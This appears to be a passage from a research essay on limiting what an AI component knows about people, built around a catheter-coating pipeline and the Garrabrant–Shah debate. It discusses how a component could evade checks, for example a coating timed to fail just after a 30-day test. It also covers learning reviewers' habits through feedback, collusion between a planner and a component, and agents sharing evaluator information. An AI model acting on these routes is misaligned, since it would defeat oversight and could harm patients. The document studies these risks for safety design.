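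Rewriting requests preserved much more quality than redacting details, but the local model scored 81.5% with no outside help. Sending out a redacted request was therefore worse than not delegating, and PAPILLON's rewriting gained only four points over the local model alone. Even that gain is uncertain, because the AI judge agreed with people only about 65–71% of the time. Some rewrites also left out what the user wanted done. When one user wanted an email rewritten, the local model asked the outside model about cost-effective transport.

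The coating firm could do as PAPILLON does and have the trusted model put the private details back after the outside model has finished. The planner could order a coating by its physical properties, then add the customer's name and the sales argument to the finished design.

### Missing context when the channel is wide

A planner that can write free text may still leave out what the recipient needs. In *PerspectiveGap*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 33 commercial models a list of roles and a shuffled set of facts and instructions, and asked them to give each role only what it needed. An attempt passed if every role received exactly the right items. The models passed 17.2% of the time on average, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed 62.0%.

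When the models assigned items to roles, they sent an average of about 2.2 unneeded items per scenario. They also omitted shared background from what a reviewer received in 17–45% of cases, depending on how the roles were arranged. Sun and colleagues examined only the models' instructions and did not run the tasks, so they could not say how many omissions would have caused a failure.

Some of the instructions prohibited things that the recipient would never have considered. A planner might make the same mistake with the coating component. The instruction "Do not try to influence the purchasing committee" would tell the component that a committee exists and that someone could influence it.

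*AppSci-Bench* (2026) traces failures to their source in a system whose coding subagent receives two free-text arguments, a task and its context. In 29 of 54 cases where the finished software mishandled a required data field, the orchestrator had the field's name but left it out of every message to the subagent. In the other 25, the orchestrator had never obtained the name. A form with required fields would prevent many of the first kind of omission, because the system would reject incomplete requests. It would not help with information that neither the orchestrator nor the form's designers had identified as necessary.

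A form can also keep a planner's mistaken beliefs out of a request. In *Lost in Delegation*, single agents with web search answered 75% of questions about facts too recent for their training data. When an orchestrator had to pass each question to another agent, accuracy fell to 66%. On older facts, both arrangements scored 77%. The drop was partly due to orchestrators adding wrong guesses to their requests. When asked for the release year of a new book called *The Calamity Club*, one orchestrator told the searching agent to look for a film. It could not have added this error if the form had only a field for the title.

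Information also gets lost on the way back. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 1,430 records in which agents had mishandled evidence. Agents had ignored a relevant result or failed to share it in 300 records, and had misread one in only 14. A restricted component therefore needs a good format for its replies as well as its instructions. If no coating can meet both the silver limit and the 30 days, the reply format needs to let the component report which two limits conflict.

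### A requirement that nobody wrote down

The coating form has no field that limits skin irritation, although part of the catheter rests against the patient's skin for weeks. A human chemist who saw the word "catheter" would probably consider irritation. The form gives the component silicone, synthetic urine and a low cost limit, so it might choose a quaternary ammonium compound, one of a family of cheap disinfectants that can irritate skin. The design could then meet every condition on the form and still be unusable.

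The full brief doesn't mention skin either, but it says what the product is, and an ordinary model could infer from that what the firm had forgotten to say. Narrowing the interface removes this clue along with the strategic information, and a component without human models may be poor at using such clues anyway. So the planner has to anticipate every important need, including those people usually leave unsaid.

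Once someone notices the omission, the firm can easily fix it by adding a field for the minimum share of cultured skin cells that must survive contact with the coating in a standard laboratory test. The component can treat this as one more number to satisfy. The new field suggests that the product touches a living body, but gives no information about the customer.

Such fields are safest if every request includes them with a strict default value, because a field that appears only in medical jobs would identify those jobs. But some jobs will then have to meet limits they don't need. For example, a pipe coating that is gentle on skin may cost more or wear out sooner than one that isn't.

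Experts could use past mistakes to build a long list of defaults, such as limits on smell, staining, flammability and damage during sterilisation. This would work best for products that resemble earlier ones. The first order for a new kind of product is the most likely to contain a need that nobody has listed, and it is also where knowing the purpose would help a component most.

### Questions and rejections

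Letting the component ask about a missing requirement would catch some of these omissions. In Narayan and colleagues' free-chat version, raising the maximum number of rounds of exchange from one to five improved accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. But a question helps only if the sender answers it. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) describes a case in which one agent asked for the text of an article it needed for its task, and the agent that had assigned the task ended the process without supplying it.

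Open questions can lead the planner to reveal more than the component needs. A narrower design would let the component choose a property from a list and request its limit, and the planner could return only a number or "no limit". The component could still find out about skin irritation, but it could not request information about who the customer is, and the planner would have no field for sending it.

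Rejections are harder to control, because even a bare "no" contains information. Suppose the firm leaves the cost limit off the form, and a manager accepts or rejects each design according to the price of the finished catheter. The component knows only that the limit lies somewhere between zero and $10.24. It proposes a design at $5.12, and the manager's verdict shows which half of the range contains the limit. Each further verdict halves the range again, so after ten designs the component has found the limit to within a cent:

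$10.24 ÷ 2¹⁰ = $0.01

In this case the component learns only a number that the firm could have sent at the start. Verdicts that depend on taste would teach it more about people. If the committee keeps refusing coatings that look yellow, the component can learn to avoid yellow without being told that anyone looks at the samples. It has then started to optimise for the committee's approval, as Kumar and Garrabrant feared.

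The firm can reveal less of the committee's taste to the component by returning measurements instead of verdicts. A report that the coating peeled after 22 days depends on the coating and the test, regardless of who ordered it. Lean's error messages have the same advantage in mathematics. When a person raises a new objection, the planner can turn it into a field, such as a maximum change in colour, and add it to all later jobs. The component would still receive a little information about the committee's taste, but only once and in a form that people can inspect.

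Another option is for the component to produce 20 designs that balance cost against durability in different ways, and for the firm to pick one without reporting which. This closes the feedback channel for that job, but it also prevents the component from improving on the chosen design. The firm might have to pay for many more designs to find one as good as a revised version would be.

Automatic checks also need care, because their correction messages can pass information to the subagent. In Ehrlich and Blackman's system, the message describes the type error and goes into the subagent's conversation. Such messages reveal only what the form requires if the checking software picks them from a fixed list, but if the planner writes them, every malformed answer gives it another chance to send free text.

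### Data tables instead of papers

Retrieved documents can undo these restrictions, because full journal articles also contain information about funders and hospitals. The firm could have another model read the articles and fill in a table with columns for the coating's ingredients, the test fluid, the temperature, the rate of silver release and the number of days before bacteria grew. FIDES's quarantined model, which gives typed answers, would suit this job.

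No known study has compared such tables with whole papers for a component of this kind. The nearest evidence comes from Narayan and colleagues, who tested GPT-4o with only selected passages. It answered questions about financial reports better when a keyword search supplied at least 50 passages than when it received the whole document. It summarised long novels worse from selected passages than from the full text, because the relevant information was spread throughout the book.

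In a technical paper, release rates and survival times usually sit in a table or a single paragraph, but the reason a coating failed may become clear only from comparing the methods, several graphs and a remark in the discussion. The tensor-network project needed the original papers because the review article left out too much of the argument. A component that has to choose a silver concentration could probably work from a table, but one that has to invent a new way of bonding silver to silicone might need the full reasoning.

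Extraction also introduces errors that the component cannot check. In a study of small models that summarised documents to help another model answer a question, He and colleagues classified the faulty summaries. Of these, 36.3% contained a wrong answer, 33.3% omitted the answer, and 30.4% lacked some of the necessary details. In the coating table, a summary might omit that one laboratory had measured silver release in pure water and another in urine, which would make their numbers look comparable when they weren't.

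The model that sends the information appears to matter more than the model that receives it. In a study of medical records by He and colleagues, enlarging the summarising model from about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters improved accuracy by 60%, while enlarging the model that read the summaries from 70 billion to 405 billion improved it by only 12%. A firm that wants its restricted component to work from tables should therefore use one of its best models to extract the data. It could also give each row a meaningless reference number, so that the component can report that row 14 looks inconsistent and the extracting model can reread the paper it came from.

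A table, like a folder of retrieved papers, can reveal the firm's concerns through what the planner chooses to put in it. A standing database with the same contents for every job would avoid this, and the component could search it without the planner. But new results would take longer to be added, and the database would cost more to maintain.

### Which tasks tolerate narrowing

A task suits a narrow interface if the firm can define success, and check whether the component has achieved it, without referring to what people think or want.

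| Task | Can the firm state success without referring to people? | Can it check the result without asking people? |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a given theorem | Yes | Yes, with a proof checker |
| Find a protein that folds into a given shape | Yes | Yes, by prediction and then experiment |
| Design a coating that meets listed limits | Yes, once the list is complete | Yes, with laboratory tests |
| Make a catheter that patients find comfortable | Only through substitutes such as stiffness | No |
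| Write a summary that reassures the committee | No | No |

The first three tasks still depend on people to choose the theorem, the shape or the limits beforehand. Narrowing the interface leaves that work with the planner and its human supervisors, and makes their mistakes more harmful because the component has less information for detecting them. The tensor-network supervisor had a readable version of the mathematics to review. A coating firm would need something similar, such as a plain-language description of each form that a doctor or nurse could read before the component starts work.

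Comfort is a borderline case. Engineers can measure a catheter's stiffness and surface friction, and a component could improve both without any concept of discomfort. But someone who understands patients has to choose those measures and decide how much friction is too much. If the component then finds a coating that is smooth in the laboratory but sticky after a week of use, the coating will meet the specification, and the firm will learn of the problem only by asking patients.

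## Would the knowledge that gets through make the system dangerous?

Even with a form, typed data and a good filter, the coating component will probably learn something about the people it works for. After a year of jobs, it might have evidence that somebody rejects expensive designs, that orders arrive in February and that another model checks its work. Some researchers would expect a very capable component to use a few clues like these to reconstruct nearly everything its developers left out. Another view is that isolated facts are fairly harmless, because they give the component neither the skill to influence people nor a reason to try. A third possibility is that the danger depends on how much knowledge gets through, how long it lasts and how capable the component is. Each position rests mostly on argument, with a few experiments on related questions.

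### Reconstructing people from a few clues

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the classic statement of the idea that small leaks defeat the design. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness, one every second, in a pattern visible only from Earth. Scientists work out that the pattern encodes a picture of another universe, made up of 4,194,304 bits (32 × 512 × 256). More pictures follow, ten years apart, and by the third the scientists have a good theory of how objects move there. Much later, they infer how the senders evolved and think. Humanity then tricks the senders into giving it internet access and gains power in their world. Time passes far more slowly for the senders, so all this takes only three days for them, and they never suspect anything.

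The senders stand for people and humanity for an AI. Yudkowsky accepts that what anyone can infer from data is limited, since each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. But 20 well-chosen bits could in principle pick out one possibility among a million. He thinks a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

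In a 2023 reply, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, argued that most data is much less useful than this. Each new frame of the apple adds less than the one before. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about two trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder, so the video contains almost no usable evidence that masses attract. Physicists had to build special equipment to isolate the effect, and titotal argues that no amount of intelligence can replace such observations.

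The same problem applies to knowledge of people. A committee might reject a coating on price because its budget is small, because a rival is cheaper or because it dislikes the sales manager. Fifty more briefs that mention the same rejection would not reveal which reason was the real one. But a component that receives verdicts on its designs can run experiments, such as submitting two coatings that differ only in colour. Titotal's objection is therefore strongest for a component that gets no feedback from people.

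Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives a more formal version of this reply. In Luuk's model, a searcher picks hypotheses to test from a pool in which a fraction r are productive. With probability β it picks the best one, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of choosing a productive hypothesis is

π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

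When productive hypotheses are rare, r is close to zero and the chance is close to β. A searcher with β = 0.9 can therefore progress at most nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1. Intelligence has no effect on how long each test takes. In simulations where tests took 100 times as long, even a perfect searcher needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4.

This follows from the model's assumptions, and Luuk acknowledges that the simulations are not evidence about real AI systems. They also give weaker support than Luuk suggests for restricting a system's starting knowledge. With fast tests, the perfect searcher, which started with 10% of the knowledge, finished in 9.4 units, while a nearly perfect one that started with 70% took 12 or 13. The scenarios differed in other ways, so they cannot isolate the effect of starting knowledge.

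The difference between fast and slow tests is still useful. The component could test a theory about the purchasing committee only when the committee makes a decision, perhaps once a year. It could test a theory about the planner in seconds, by asking a question and reading the reply. So it would probably learn the planner's habits first, and a planner that answers freely could then tell it about everyone else.

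Luuk also argues that a correct guess becomes knowledge only once someone has confirmed it. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012. A component might act on an unconfirmed guess about its reviewers, but if the guess was wrong, the component could reveal itself.

The reconstruction argument does rule out some promises about safety. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists types of claim that developers might defend with evidence, including that a system is "knowledge-limited", meaning that it can neither access nor infer information outside its authorised domain. The experiments on guessing facts about writers make the inference part very hard to defend for any component that reads ordinary text. Developers could more easily support a claim about how much the component could infer from a given number of jobs.

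### Facts without skill or a motive

An argument by Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* supports the view that small leaks matter little. They describe three properties that make an AI an agent: goals, intelligence (which includes knowledge), and "affordances", the actions available to it. In their view, an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most risks of this kind. They suggest training narrow systems that lack expertise in areas such as persuasion and hacking. Such a system could be superhuman in its own field but still unable to escape by itself.

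*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a similar scheme, in which risk generally increases with autonomy, generality and intelligence in a particular domain. Its example of high intelligence in a narrow domain is protein folding. Under either scheme, learning that a committee meets in March would hardly change how dangerous a chemistry component is.

However, the messages in a pipeline often contain goals as well as facts. "Reassure the committee" is a goal about people, and a component trained to follow instructions will pursue it. A harmful goal could also come from training, as Hubinger feared, and then a message would need to supply only the information the component lacked.

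A message can also carry skill. Luuk points out that a good procedure can substitute for intelligence, as when someone follows a recipe they could never have invented. If the planner attaches a tested script for calming an unhappy buyer, the component may be able to use it without knowledge of why it works. Skill gained this way would probably be shallow, like the programming talkie learned from a few examples.

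Some harms require very little skill with people. If the component learns that the laboratory tests each coating for 30 days, it could design one that fails on day 31. It would need a reason to do this, but it wouldn't need to understand persuasion or the patients it would hurt. Its lack of skill with people is therefore a much better reason to think it won't manipulate them than to think it won't evade checks, and facts about how people check its work deserve the most protection.

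### Amount, persistence and capability

Small leaks can add up if the component remembers them. Suppose the firm's reviewer has one of 1,024 equally likely sets of habits, and each job gives the component a tenth of a bit of information about which one. After 100 jobs, the component could have as much as 10 bits, enough to identify the reviewer's habits exactly. The real total would probably be lower, because clues from similar jobs overlap. If the component started each job with no memory of the others, it would never have more than a tenth of a bit.

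The "Scientist AI" that Bengio and colleagues propose uses this protection. It answers questions about the world without pursuing goals of its own, and it carries nothing over from one question to the next, so identical questions get the same answer. They still worry that a hidden agent inside the system could work out its situation from the question itself. They recommend leaving out any reference to the AI. If that is impossible, the question can include an instruction to assume that the system is disconnected from the world. The first safeguard suits a restricted component better, because the component would learn from the second that it is an AI whose influence somebody wants to limit.

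Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, has argued that capability matters as well. In a public conversation with Scott Garrabrant in 2021, he said that a technical system without knowledge of people would be less risky than the alternatives if it was only somewhat more intelligent than humans. He found a much more intelligent one more frightening. If it had goals, it might seek more resources and so have a reason to learn about the outside world. It could then learn about people very quickly and turn against them. Garrabrant did not want to rely on such systems forever, and agreed that they would only postpone part of the problem.

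No experiment has tested Shah's prediction, but some results are consistent with it. Larger language models guessed facts about writers more accurately, and as Marosi and Antal's filtered chess models improved, they needed fewer examples to recover a missing skill. An interface that is safe for one version of the coating component may therefore be too wide for the next. The firm would have to retest the interface after every upgrade, even if the messages stayed the same.

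### What oversight teaches a system

Garrabrant and Shah disagreed most about oversight. By 2021, Garrabrant had changed his mind about the main reason to avoid human models. In their original paper, he and Kumar had warned that modelling people is close to manipulating them. He now thought this mattered mainly because overseers would struggle to tell the two apart. He thought that with 20 years of serious effort, researchers might learn to distinguish an AI thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing an AI that modelled people for legitimate reasons from one trying to manipulate them. A ban on all thought about people would give overseers a much clearer line to enforce.

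On this argument, even a harmless leak makes the component harder to monitor. If the coating brief mentions the purchasing committee, the component has to process that mention to read the brief. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the component represented a person would then go off during ordinary work. The firm's staff would soon learn to ignore it, and might also ignore the first sign of manipulation. Some evidence suggests that such a monitor could work if leaks were rare. Rathi and Radford could detect medical text from the internal activity of models that had learned almost no medicine, though nobody has shown the same for text about people.

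Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to detect in a system that models people, but he was more optimistic about human oversight. People who examine how a system reaches its answers can correct bad reasoning before it causes harm. But their corrections also teach the system about people, because feedback on reasoning reveals how the reviewers think and what they find acceptable. Feedback on results, such as laboratory measurements, can contain almost none of this information.

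Shah said he had not appreciated this before the conversation. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might increase the information about people tenfold in a physics system, but by only about 1% in a sales system. He made up the numbers to illustrate the contrast, and neither man offered measurements.

Withholding this feedback also carries a risk. The system would have to discover how to reason by trial and error, a process Garrabrant compared to evolution, and might end up with methods that people cannot understand. He thought the two risks were too different to compare directly, so researchers should work on both. As a compromise, the coating firm could let people inspect the component's reasoning and reject its designs without sending their comments back. But it could not then correct the component's mistakes through training.

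A participant in the discussion pointed out that an AI might attack whoever controls its sandbox without knowing that they are human. It would need only the idea of another agent, or perhaps just a flaw in the software. Garrabrant agreed that reasoning about agents in general is worrying, though less so than reasoning about humans. A component trained only on chemistry might not have the idea of another agent, but one trained on game theory or computer security probably would.

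Neither Garrabrant nor Shah expected a technical AI without human models to solve the wider safety problem. Garrabrant thought the idea deserved more attention because so few people were working on it and he knew of no plan likely to succeed. Shah thought that building AI with human oversight was more than 100 times as likely to work, but he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering, and away from sales and marketing.

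### When would the research matter?

Shah raised a more practical doubt in 2019, in a comment on Kumar and Garrabrant's paper. An AI could behave in a vast number of ways, and each bit of information about what people want rules out half of them. The most useful systems will gather the most bits and interpret them correctly, and by then they will also understand people well. A system without this knowledge will be less useful, so competitors will probably build systems that have it.

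Shah concluded that the research would matter mainly in two unlikely situations. In the first, countries coordinate closely enough to hold back the more useful systems. In the second, one developer gets far enough ahead to use a restricted system for a "pivotal act", a step that changes the world enough to remove the danger from other AI projects. People would have to plan the act largely by themselves, because the system could not predict how society would respond.

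One reply was that the first developers of very advanced AI would be short of time and experience, and that a system unable to manipulate its operators would make their task easier, even if it was less capable in other ways. In the 2021 discussion, another participant suggested that advanced technology alone could bring great influence, as nuclear weapons might have done in 1800. Shah doubted this would work for anyone who was not already a major power. Someone else added that being in charge of the world would not make AI safe.

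These arguments concern developers who rely on a restricted system for everything. A firm that uses one as part of a pipeline loses much less, because its planner can deal with customers and regulators. The firm could still benefit from the restriction if the component turned out to have harmful goals, without carrying out any pivotal act. But this more practical arrangement puts an AI with ordinary knowledge of people in charge of the restricted one.

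### The planner knows about people anyway

The coating firm's system as a whole has knowledge of both chemistry and people, so keeping the two in separate components may seem pointless. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they note that narrow agents with self-preservation goals might collude, each supplying skills the others lack. They conclude that the safest AI would have no goals, however narrow or broad its knowledge.

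More recent work applies the same reasoning to ordinary cooperation. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes that general intelligence could emerge as a "patchwork" of specialised agents, and considers standards such as the Model Context Protocol essential to this. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) uses an economic model to show how a team can achieve more than any of its members when nobody has all the necessary skills. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) argues that better communication between agents can give the group new abilities without changing any agent. If so, the coating firm could test its planner and its component separately and miss what they can do together.

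These arguments are theoretical, and coordination is difficult in practice. *Organizing Intelligence* reports that, according to OpenAI researchers, training several agents together easily produces agents that work independently. But agents sometimes coordinate without permission, as OpenAI's did when they shared information about how evaluators scored them. Those agents were general-purpose models, so the episode is only indirect evidence about a restricted component.

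How much the component's ignorance helps depends on which part of the system is untrustworthy.

| Planner | Component | What ignorance can prevent | Threats that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | Trustworthy | Designs fitted to the reviewers' taste | Mistakes and missing requirements |
| Trustworthy | Harmful goals | Much of the planning that depends on people | Sabotage, attacks on software, leading questions to the planner |
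| Harmful goals | Obedient | Very little | Harmful work ordered in innocent-looking pieces |
| Harmful goals | Harmful goals | Planning around people until the planner explains them | Collusion |

An untrustworthy planner could ask the component for a coating that releases a certain compound after 60 days, without mentioning that the compound is toxic to patients. An ordinary model might ask what the coating was for and refuse to continue. A component with no concept of a patient would be less likely to object, so its ignorance could make this threat worse. The planner would at least have to state its requirements in messages that people can inspect, though those people might not recognise the danger either.

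The design is more useful if the planner is trustworthy and the component is not. The component could still sabotage a coating or exploit a flaw in its software. But it would struggle to plan a long deception involving people it knew little about, unless it could get the planner to tell it more. The design's value therefore depends on the planner being honest and careful about what it reveals.

A simple calculation shows why this dependence matters. One of the comments on Kumar and Garrabrant's paper imagines three safeguards, each with a 60% chance of stopping an accident. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

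1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%

If they always fail together, the chance is only 60%. The component's ignorance may be fairly independent of a safeguard such as a laboratory test, but it depends on the planner's honesty, because a dishonest planner can tell the component whatever it needs to know. If the same company trained the planner and the component by similar methods, a single flaw in training could also give both harmful goals.

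Luuk would put more effort into limiting what AI systems can do without approval. In the simulations with fast tests, adding ten steps that required authorisation reduced the advantage of a highly intelligent searcher over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. This result also depends on the model's assumptions, especially that the searcher cannot get around the checks. For a coating, the checks include laboratory tests and a regulator's approval, which apply whatever the designer knows about people. The laboratory could strengthen its tests by keeping some samples well past the required 30 days, without telling the planner or the component how long.
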